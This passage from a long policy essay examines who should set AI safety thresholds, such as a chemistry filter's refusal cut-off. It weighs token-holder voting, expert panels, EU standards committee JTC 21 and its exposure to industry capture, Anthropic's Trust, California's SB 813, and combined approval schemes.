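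Most of these votes were easy to predict because the winning side usually had nearly all the support. On the 156 proposals where the winner had no more than 60 percent, the agent matched the result only 54.2 percent of the time. These close votes are where a delegate's judgment matters. Newer models might do better on them, but a higher score wouldn't settle whether such agents make good representatives, because the experiment measured agreement with the winning side, which often means the largest holders. An investor needs an agent that votes as she would, even when she is in the minority, and Capponi and colleagues didn't test that.

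Agents could also concentrate voting power again in another way. If 5,000 holders use agents that run on the same company's model, a flaw in that model can change all their votes at once. The company might have more influence than any delegate at Compound, and it might also be one of the developers that the chemistry rule is supposed to restrain.

Recusal is one possible safeguard. A proposal written for Polkadot's token holders in September 2025 would have delegates who use AI disclose any onward delegation and recuse themselves from decisions about governing AI delegates. The proposal describes these duties as mandatory, but under its wording delegates need only consider recusal, and enforcement would depend on later reviews rather than code. A standards body would need a narrower rule, because nearly everything it decides concerns AI. It could bar an agent from voting when the maker of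 the underlying model would gain or lose from the result.

Holders could avoid much of this danger by using agents to watch delegates rather than to vote. In Fabi and colleagues' model, people stop checking because it costs more than it is worth to them. An agent that compared each of Ana's votes with her published number might cost a few cents, less than the 20 cents that checking was worth even to a trusting holder. It could alert her investors the day she broke her promise, and they could then decide for themselves whether to take back their votes.

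## Which questions should be left to appointed experts?

Ana has her votes because token holders trust her. A panel of toxicologists would owe its power to what its members know about poisons, and a fund couldn't take it over by buying or renting votes. The argument for letting such a panel decide the chemistry rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some answers are better than others.
2. Some people know which answers are better.
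3. Everyone else can identify those people.
4. Therefore, those people should decide.

Philosophers have objected to every step, but the objections are much stronger for some parts of the chemistry rule than for others.

### From knowing better to being in charge

The number of poisonings that a cut-off prevents is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows it. How many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one poisoning is a different sort of question, and well-informed people could disagree about it forever. Still, almost everyone accepts that some answers are better than others, since a filter that refused every question about bleach would plainly be a bad one. If no answer were better than any other, the body could set the cut-off by tossing a coin and would have no reason to hold a vote.

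Experts may also know less than they think. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from nearly 300 political experts over about two decades. The forecasts were often less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable where events follow regular patterns and people quickly learn whether they were right. A chemist who tests a filter on 10,000 questions gets that feedback in an afternoon, but nobody gets it on estimates of how often a chatbot's answer leads to a gas attack. A toxicologist's estimate may still be better than an investor's. That is a good reason to consult the toxicologist, but a weaker reason to make the estimate binding.

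Someone then has to pick the experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He suggested comparing their arguments, their support from other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. The people who know a filter best often work for the company that built it, so the best-qualified candidates often have a conflict of interest. Track records are more useful. A standards body could ask candidates to predict how many harmless questions a new filter will refuse, and appoint those who come closest. This test would identify people who predict well, but no similar test identifies people who are good at weighing the harm of a delayed treatment against the risk of an attack.

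In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but this doesn't give her the right to control his diet. Estlund thinks that power over people needs a justification that no reasonable person would reject, and that no proposed list of wise rulers would meet this standard. Even if a panel consisted of the best-informed chemists, other people could reasonably suspect that chemists share a bias nobody has noticed yet.

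Jason Brennan replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that voters also exercise power over other people, so a majority needs a justification too. He argues that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions, much as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence. This is a powerful objection to letting uninformed token holders set the cut-off, but ruling out incompetent deciders doesn't establish that the most competent people should decide alone.

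Expertise can be the reason for appointing someone, but the authority comes from whoever makes the appointment. An air traffic controller can give orders to pilots because a government created her job, and she got the job because she is good at it. The legitimacy of an expert panel therefore depends on the body that appoints it, and the panel can't make up for an illegitimate appointment by being right.

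Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens shouldn't have to defer blindly, that is, obey decisions they can neither check nor influence. She adds that a good decision may fail in practice if the public hasn't come to accept it. For example, a nurse who thinks the filter is foolish may switch to an assistant without one.

People routinely defer to experts, and few check the calculations before they cross a bridge. Drivers have grounds for that trust because building codes are public, independent inspectors visit, and courts hear claims when something collapses. A chemistry panel that published its tests and had to answer objections would come much closer to providing such safeguards than one that only announced a number.

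### The value judgment inside a threshold

These objections matter more if experts can't assess facts without making value judgments, as the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should be more certain that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

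A filter makes this judgment a million times a day. Let w be the kind of number that Ana could publish: how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. The strict cut-off misses 5 dangerous questions a day and the looser one 30, so the daily costs, measured in needless refusals, are:

strict: 5w + 20,000

looser: 30w + 1,000

The strict cut-off does less harm overall if w, the number of needless refusals that would be as bad as one dangerous answer, is above 760. Someone who puts w at 500 should choose the looser cut-off, and someone who puts it at 1,000 should choose the strict one. Chemists can supply every number in these formulas except w.

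Suppose the panel also tests a middle setting, which misses 15 dangerous questions and refuses 5,000 harmless ones.

| Cut-off | Dangerous questions answered | Harmless questions refused | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 30 | 1,000 | below 267 |
| Middle | 15 | 5,000 | 267 to 1,500 |
| Strict | 5 | 20,000 | above 1,500 |

The people who put w at 500 and at 1,000 disagreed when they had two options, but both should prefer a third, middle option. Whoever chooses which settings to test can therefore change the result without voting. A panel should test the whole range and publish the results, rather than recommend one setting or offer a choice of two.

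### Ten journalists and 114 members of the public

If experts and the public gave w the same value, it would matter less who chose it. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues compared experts and laypeople on a different question: how an AI system should describe a political video.

Researchers first interviewed ten American journalists and media specialists for about an hour each. These experts explained how they would analyse a video of a presidential debate, then read and criticised a description by ChatGPT. Next, 114 Americans who use AI tools read GPT-4's account of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate. They discussed it with a chatbot and then with each other, and voted on four options: keeping the model as it was, adding more specific facts, building in user feedback, or analysing the speakers' emotions. The researchers split these participants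 into four groups to compare voting rules.

In each of the four groups, participants gave on average 33 to 43 percent of their voting tokens to more specific facts and 24 to 31 percent to analysing emotions, which always came second. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline result, that the public wanted factual clarity and emotional neutrality while experts emphasised emotion and narrative. The journalists did complain that the description was accurate but left out the personal attacks and drama, but some lay participants made the same complaint, and one objected that the model had missed a heated argument.

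Unlike the lay participants, the journalists never voted on the four options, so we don't know whether they would also have ranked facts first. Sharma and colleagues found the journalists through personal connections, and ten people are too few to represent the profession. Half of the lay participants were Democrats, and none was older than 54. OpenAI funded the work, and some participants doubted that their votes would change any model.

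The study is therefore weak evidence that experts and the public have different priorities, and it wasn't designed to find out whose were better. But storytelling is part of a journalist's job, so the journalists' complaint that the description lacked it suggests that a panel drawn from a single profession may treat that profession's habits as requirements for everybody.

### Four panels with four different powers

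Several bodies of appointed experts already deal with AI or online content. The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel on general-purpose AI models. Meta's Oversight Board reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms under a 2019 charter. Anthropic has a trust that helps choose its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the founding terms, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before a planned public share sale, gives newer ones. California's SB 813, signed by the governor on 9 September 2026, lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text.

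| | EU scientific panel | Meta's Oversight Board | Anthropic's Trust | California's verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | European Commission | Trustees of a separate trust, after the board proposes members | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Government Operations Agency |
| Money | Public funds | A trust that Meta finances | Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic | Fees from the developers they assess |
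| Information | Can ask the Commission to demand documents | Case material from Meta | Notice of certain major company actions | Whatever the client agrees to share |
| Removal | Commission can decline to renew two-year terms | Trustees, but not because of a member's rulings | One-year terms; trustees vote on successors | Agency can suspend or end the designation |
| Binding power | None; issues alerts | Rulings on individual posts | Elects and removes most directors | None |

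The EU panel comes closest to separating advice from decisions. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and they can alert the Commission if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. However, the Commission chooses the experts and does not have to act on their alerts.

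Meta's Oversight Board mainly interprets rules. If it had the same powers over the chemistry rule, it could order an assistant to answer the toxicology student but only recommend a different cut-off. Meta keeps control of the rules. In January 2025 the company loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and three months later the board criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

Anthropic's trustees choose people rather than write rules. Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the company on AI's benefits and risks. The company's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and trustees have elected their successors since. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. More recent ones include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, according to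 CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The trustees can't set a safety threshold. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the prospectus also gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. They have to work through the directors they elect. Two of those directors, the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

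A single vacancy can end a majority. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant on 7 October 2026. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, with Anthropic's chief executive entitled to break a tie.

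The registration statement confirms that the Trust elects most of the directors. It also gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Under the founding terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who helped design the Trust call this "a kind of failsafe" and explain that the required supermajority grows over time. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees can restrain the company only while the founders and employees don't unite against them.

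California's organisations would measure risk, but the law names nobody to decide how much risk is acceptable. Each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing among applicants, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers pay the organisations market rates, and the law forbids fees that depend on the result. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes one organisation's benchmarks can hire another or none. Failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

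An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version of the bill that included a state commission on AI standards and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The signed law contains neither. A summary in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that a still earlier version might have protected developers of certified models from liability. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to take part, but it would also have given private assessors considerable power over whether an injured person could win in court.

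### Let experts measure and someone else set the risk

The filter example suggests a way to divide the work. Experts would measure what each setting does, predict the harm and publish their uncertainty. Another body would choose w, and the experts would then find the setting that fits it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended a similar division in 1956, in reply to Rudner. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide what to do about it.

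For the chemistry rule, this would mean that only toxicologists judge how poisons work, but they don't decide how much inconvenience nurses should put up with. Two people who want different cut-offs could also more easily check whether they disagree about the test results or about w.

But Rudner had anticipated this answer. A scientist who reports a probability has decided that the evidence for it is good enough, which is still a value judgment. Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that scientists make such judgments even when classifying data. On three occasions, pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study, and they counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks needless regulation, but leaving them out risks missing a cause of cancer.

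The chemists who test the filter would have the same problem. Suppose the strict cut-off stops 25 more dangerous questions a day than the looser one, but 15 of them ask for facts that appear in any university textbook, and the chemists could reasonably label those 15 dangerous or harmless. If they choose harmless, the strict cut-off stops only 10 more dangerous questions a day and refuses 19,015 more harmless ones. It is then the better choice only if w is above about 1,900, instead of 760. If the other body had set w at 1,000, the chemists' labels would switch its choice from the strict cut-off to the looser one, even though the chemists had never discussed values.

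The panel can reduce this problem by publishing the borderline questions and reporting the results under both labels. The other body then has to choose the label as well. That is sensible when there are 15 such questions, but it becomes impractical if there are 15,000.

Predictions are harder to leave to experts than measurements. Over a year, the looser cut-off lets through 9,125 more dangerous questions than the strict one. That means one extra attack in about 1,100 years if one answer in 10 million leads to an attack, or one in about 11 years if one in 100,000 does. Honest experts could defend either figure, so someone must decide whether to plan for the higher risk, and a panel that reports only its best guess makes that decision for everyone.

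A single number for w also doesn't show who is harmed. Two filters could refuse the same number of harmless questions, but one might mostly refuse questions from curious teenagers and the other questions from poison-control centres. The experts won't report this difference unless someone has asked them to measure it, and they may not think of it themselves.

This is a good reason not to keep the two bodies too far apart. In 1983, the US National Research Council recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but advised against giving the two tasks to separate organisations. In 1996, it also recommended involving affected people from the start, when experts are still deciding what to study. Under that approach, nurses could help choose the test questions before the chemists ran the filter on them.

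All of this takes weeks, so in an emergency whoever is on duty has to judge both how dangerous the flaw is and how many harmless questions to block until someone fixes it.

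## How can industry capture the committees that write AI standards?

Companies can get onto a formal standards committee more easily than onto an appointed panel, where somebody has to choose the members. A company joins a national standards body, pays a fee and asks to send people. The companies that a standard is supposed to restrain can therefore help to write it. The EU relies on a committee of this kind for much of the technical detail of its AI Act.

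Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee, JTC 21, in 2021. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, according to Euronews (2025). In 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards to support the EU's AI Act. These mostly concern high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts. General-purpose models, which power assistants that answer chemistry questions, have a separate code of practice, but JTC 21 faces the same kind of choice as whoever sets the chemistry cut-off. The Act says any risk left after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable", and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out that the committee has to work out what that means.

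### What a company gains by following the standard

A standard gets its legal effect in five steps:

1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists what the standards must cover.
2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft and try to reach consensus. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers, not for their countries.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body, and the national bodies vote.
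4. The national bodies hold a final ballot, the Formal Vote.
5. The Commission checks the text and, if it is satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

The fifth step is the valuable one for developers. In a February 2026 reply to an official inquiry, the European Commission explains that a company relying on a published standard automatically counts as complying with the corresponding law, a benefit known as the presumption of conformity. A company that ignores the standard must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Most companies will probably follow the standard because it is safer, so a loophole in it is almost as useful to them as a loophole in the law. For most high-risk systems, the company also assesses its own compliance.

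Only countries can vote. Each national body decides its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members, and its delegation must present that position at the European level.

The EU also funds four organisations to represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), the environment (ECOS) and small businesses (SBS). They can take part in drafting and submit an opinion at the enquiry and the Formal Vote. But this opinion isn't part of the ballot and doesn't affect the outcome, according to slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) prepared for committee officers.

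### Counting the people in the room

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom other members had named in posts, and a few from online profiles for talks and conferences. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

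The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the search missed 57 people. The share of companies and consultancies could then be as low as 39 percent, if none of the missing people worked for them, or as high as 68 percent, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants may well be, because it could help them find clients.

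In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), sent in January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In a February 2026 reply, however, it cited a later survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The two statements could both be true, since the membership may have changed. But the survey results are on a platform that outsiders can't open, and the Commission's reply didn't give the response rate or explain whether a self-employed consultant counts as independent.

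The national committees matter more for the votes, and a few of them do publish their members.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | More than half | About 20% | 2 of 89 members |
| Netherlands | 30 of 52 members | Not given | Fewer than the branches of Philips |

Corporate Europe Observatory made these counts itself, and three countries are too few to represent all 34. Still, the counts suggest that a country's vote doesn't necessarily have a public-interest majority behind it.

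Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can also join several national bodies. One expert described people from seven countries who turned out to "all have the same line manager", though their very similar opinions had looked like consensus.

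This resembles a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many, except that all seven people are real and the rules allow it. Checking their identities wouldn't help, because it wouldn't show who employs them. Consultants' affiliations are even harder to trace, since they don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. This gives them influence over how the national committees reach their positions and how forcefully the delegations defend them. It doesn't give Microsoft three votes, because a delegation head can't depart from the position the national committee agreed.

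### What it costs to keep up

Experts typically pay their own travel and hotel bills. One person from a non-profit waited nine months just for access to the documents. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, said that attending meetings while collecting members' feedback was a full-time job.

EU grants cover much of this for the four funded organisations. On average, ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000 in operating grants, while SBS receives €1.65 million for specific projects. The total of about €4.2 million a year has to cover every field of European standards, not just AI.

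The money does buy some influence. SBS chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. So the organisations without a vote sometimes have a better chance of shaping the text than a country that votes on it at the end.

But the four organisations have no automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC, the two worldwide bodies whose texts are the starting point for many European standards. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 had a high or very high similarity to ISO and IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international texts, and six of the editors worked for companies. A civil society expert who joins when the draft reaches Europe may find the main definitions already in place.

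### A definition of risk that makes room for profit

The best-documented dispute over such a text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees said there was "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to make ISO/IEC 42001 the EU's standard for quality management.

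The Commission concluded that 42001 was unsuitable because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. The same expert said that the ISO and IEC definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. In the chemistry example, a developer could add $10 million in lost business to the needless refusals caused by the strict cut-off, and weigh both against the extra poisonings it would prevent.

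The push may have been an attempt at capture, but it didn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a public interest, a shift away from it, and deliberate action by an industry that helped cause the shift. The Act establishes the public interest, but the shift didn't happen. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, and in October 2025 the working group agreed on the draft unanimously. The push is some evidence of deliberate action, although the account of it comes from one unnamed witness, and a company that already follows 42001 elsewhere would save money under a single worldwide standard even if nobody wanted weaker rules.

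The argument still delayed the work by more than a year. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that the big companies may have wanted the delay, but the only evidence they offered was the companies' motive.

The episode also shows that depending on industry is different from being captured by it. JTC 21 needs people who have built AI systems, and most of them work for the companies. This gives companies the opportunity to shape a standard in their favour, but someone with enough knowledge can still notice. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope. Later that year, the Commission asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft, and the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness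 Newsletter* (2025).

### Late standards and a missing vote

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to deliver the requested standards by August 2025, but the first only reached public enquiry that autumn. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, many of the experts who had joined were also new to drafting standards. Opening the committee to more people probably made it both fairer and slower.

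In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the Formal Vote.

The leaders of several of the standards projects objected that finishing drafts in handpicked groups broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC (2025) replied that the measures were temporary, that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft, and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. ETUC reported in November that JTC 21's chair had then prepared a plan to carry out the measures while taking the experts' concerns into account.

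If a draft passes its enquiry and skips the Formal Vote, the committee will deal with the comments only in the next version. Suppose a nurse points out during the enquiry that a medical filter in the draft blocks questions about overdoses. Even if she is right, the flawed version could still go to the Commission, which might approve it. Companies could then rely on it while the committee works on a replacement. The four funded organisations also lose one of their two chances to submit an opinion.

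It is less clear whether the small drafting groups helped industry. A group of "already-active experts" may favour large companies, which can afford to keep their experts active. However, a company can't fill a small group with colleagues from seven countries. The members' names and employers would help to settle the question, but CEN and CENELEC's statement doesn't list them.

Because of the delay, the Commission proposed changing the law on 19 November 2025. The duties for high-risk systems, due to apply from August 2026, would instead apply only once standards and other support tools were available. This was reasonable for small companies that needed guidance, but it also meant that committee members could help postpone their own employers' duties by continuing to disagree. The proposal limited this by setting final deadlines of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 for different kinds of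 system, whether or not the standards were ready. The first deadline is 16 months later than originally planned.

Delays and skipped steps both damage the committee's legitimacy, and fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. People go without the protection promised in the Act for as long as the standards are delayed, but skipping steps gives the losing side a better reason to reject the result.

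### Independent chairs and private workshops

The EU used another method for general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT. Independent chairs led the drafting of a voluntary code of practice that companies could use to show they comply with the Act. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake and several academics. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The first draft appeared in November 2024.

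The developers also had workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs that other participants couldn't attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later alleged in a report that Big Tech had enjoyed "structural advantages from early on in the process" (quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*). Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the report accuses of having privileged access.

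The workshops are open to fair complaint because developers could answer their critics' arguments without the critics hearing the answers. But access alone doesn't establish capture, because the chairs may have needed facts that only the developers had. Showing capture would require comparing successive drafts, finding protections that became weaker, and tracing the changes to arguments that the companies knew were bad or to pressure unrelated to the arguments.

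Corporate Europe Observatory considers the process of drafting the code at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. But it was better protected in one respect, because companies had to persuade independent chairs to change the code, whereas a company's employee can edit a JTC 21 standard. Outsiders would have had more reason to trust the chairs' independence if the chairs had published what the developers asked for in the workshops and which requests were accepted.

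### The case for letting industry write the rules

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, defend private standards as a "second-best" choice. They accept that a perfect regulator would be expert, quick and democratically accountable, but they don't think one can exist, so they compare private committees with existing governments.

Supporters of private committees argue first that industry knows more about AI than governments do. Governments struggle to hire AI specialists when companies can offer a new PhD as much as $800,000 a year, and officials often hear about technical advances long after the people who made them. The first draft of the EU AI Act was written for AI systems that each serve a particular use, and legislators had to overhaul it after ChatGPT appeared. Private committees can also compete with one another, so a standard that works badly may lose out to a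 better one. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many governments backed an elaborate set of network standards called OSI, but a simpler set that engineers had already tested on real networks became the basis of the internet.

The argument from speed is weak for JTC 21, which took about two and a half years to get from the Commission's request to the first public enquiry. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge part of the problem, which is that consensus becomes harder as more people join. The argument from competition is also weaker in Europe. A company that dislikes a purely voluntary standard can adopt a rival one, but a rival doesn't bring the presumption of conformity unless the Commission publishes a reference to it.

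Mueller and Yoo take capture seriously, but they argue that rich companies influence governments too, and that the AI industry is not a single bloc. Chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and the firms that build on their models often want different things.

The first reply is correct, but it only shows that capture is a problem everywhere. The second works when capture would favour one company over its rivals, but not when it would benefit all of them at the public's expense. If one developer proposed a safety test that only its own model could pass, its rivals would object. They would have much less reason to object to a looser chemistry cut-off, which would let all of them refuse fewer customers.

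### Seats, disclosure, cooling-off periods and published votes

Paying for more public-interest seats would help people attend, but the majority could still override their objections. Suppose a committee has 100 members, 15 of them from civil society, and nearly all of the 15 oppose a draft that the other 85 support. Mueller and Yoo think the usual definition of consensus could still allow the draft to pass if the chair has made a real effort to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each group instead, so that the 15 could block the draft.

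Industry would get the same power to block standards, and may need it less, because a deadlocked committee produces no new standard, which often suits the companies that the standard would have restrained. It would be safer to give civil society members a more limited right. If most of them object to a standard, they could publish their reasons and require an outside reviewer to answer them before the standard takes effect.

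An easier remedy would be a public page where members name their employers and consultants name their clients. Anyone could then see when seven speakers worked for the same company, and the chair could treat their seven opinions as one. Corporate Europe Observatory has asked for rules on membership and transparency like those for the European Commission's own expert groups. The Commission answers that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the AI companies and their knowledge. That is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but it doesn't rule out requiring members to disclose them.

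Even the Commission can't currently tell from the membership list whom an expert works for, because the list gives only the national body that appointed each person. The code of conduct also bars members from naming other participants or their employers without consent when they use meeting information that isn't in the official minutes.

A cooling-off period, which makes people wait before they move from a company to a public role, would do little to limit industry influence among ordinary committee members. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current and six former IBM employees among the people it identified, and it would be odd to bar the former employees while the current ones kept their seats. The rule makes more sense for people who are supposed to be neutral, such as chairs, editors and reviewers. The Commission used to rely on the consultancy EY to assess draft standards, although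 EY works for several companies in the industry and has people on JTC 21. The Commission has confirmed that its own staff, not EY, will assess the AI standards.

Publishing drafts, amendments and votes would do the most to make capture detectable, because Carpenter and Moss's test depends on knowing who changed what. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argues that this doesn't apply to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards.

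The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the matter after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory (Anjinho, 2025). In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had explained how it monitors the work. But she considered transparency unresolved and noted that the Court had not decided whether the public should see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

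Publishing full transcripts might make experts less frank. A committee could avoid most of that harm by publishing only each amendment, the proposer's employer, the reason for accepting or rejecting it, and each country's vote. Researchers could then check whether the committee repeatedly accepted one company's amendments and whether those amendments weakened the standard.

If the Commission had been willing to accept ISO/IEC 42001 as the EU's quality-management standard, none of these measures would have stopped it. The Commission had its own experts and could withhold the legal benefit that companies wanted. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have no such reviewer if it goes ahead without government oversight. Its founders would then have to give someone outside the three companies the power to send a draft back.

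## Can token holders, delegates and experts check one another?

Letting outsiders send a draft back is one way to check the people who write a rule. A standards body could also combine token holders, delegates and experts in other ways. These differ most in what happens when nobody is paying attention.

| Arrangement | How it works | If nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Prior expert review | Experts must pass a proposal before anyone votes on it | It goes no further |
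| Two chambers | Two separate groups must both approve it | It fails |
| Veto | One body approves it, and another can block it before a deadline | It passes |
| Enact by default | It takes effect unless enough voters object in time | It passes |
| Delayed execution | An approved proposal waits for a fixed period | It takes effect when the wait ends |
| Emergency power with later ratification | A small body acts at once, and voters decide afterwards whether to keep the measure | The measure stays or lapses, depending on the rules |

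Arbitrum, a low-cost transaction network built on Ethereum, has used a proposal process that enacts rules by default. In July 2026 its members were considering guidelines on the use of AI in forum discussions. According to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 100*, these would take effect after 14 days unless delegates with at least 5 percent of the delegated votes objected, which would trigger an ordinary vote.

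Letting proposals pass unless enough token holders object saves people from voting on trivial changes, but whether voters can block a proposal depends on the threshold. Suppose a standards body has 10 million tokens and the holders of 630,000 of them usually vote, about the average turnout in DAOs. If blocking a proposal takes 5 percent of all tokens, the holders of about four-fifths of those 630,000 must object. If it takes 20 percent, the usual voters can't block a proposal even if they all object.

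### The price of three approvals

Suppose an expert panel, a council of delegates and a vote of token holders must all approve any new chemistry rule. Developers have a 20 percent chance of capturing each body, and capturing one doesn't make the others easier to capture. A captured body does what developers want, and an uncaptured one always decides well.

A harmful rule that developers want passes only if they capture all three bodies:

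0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent

A good rule that they dislike fails if they capture at least one:

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.488, or 48.8 percent

With a single body, both figures would be 20 percent. Requiring fewer approvals also changes them:

| Approvals needed | Harmful rule passes | Good rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Any two | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.8% |

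Requiring approval from all three bodies favours developers when the default is no rule, but protects the public when the default is a ban. If there is no chemistry rule yet and developers want to keep it that way, they need to capture only one body, and they succeed 48.8 percent of the time. If assistants may not answer chemistry questions until the three bodies approve a filter, developers who want a dangerously loose filter must capture all three, and they succeed 0.8 percent of the time.

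A ban has drawbacks too. Nurses get no answers while the bodies deliberate, and a developer with an approved filter could capture one body to keep a rival's good filter off the market.

These figures also depend on the three bodies being independent. If one company appoints everyone, it may capture all three bodies together or none of them, and the chance that the harmful rule passes returns to 20 percent. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that one company controls all three at once, and each body's total risk of capture stays at 20 percent, the harmful rule passes about 10 percent of the time, roughly 12 times as often as with independent bodies. It would be better to find out who appoints the three bodies before adding a fourth.

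### Optimism's two houses

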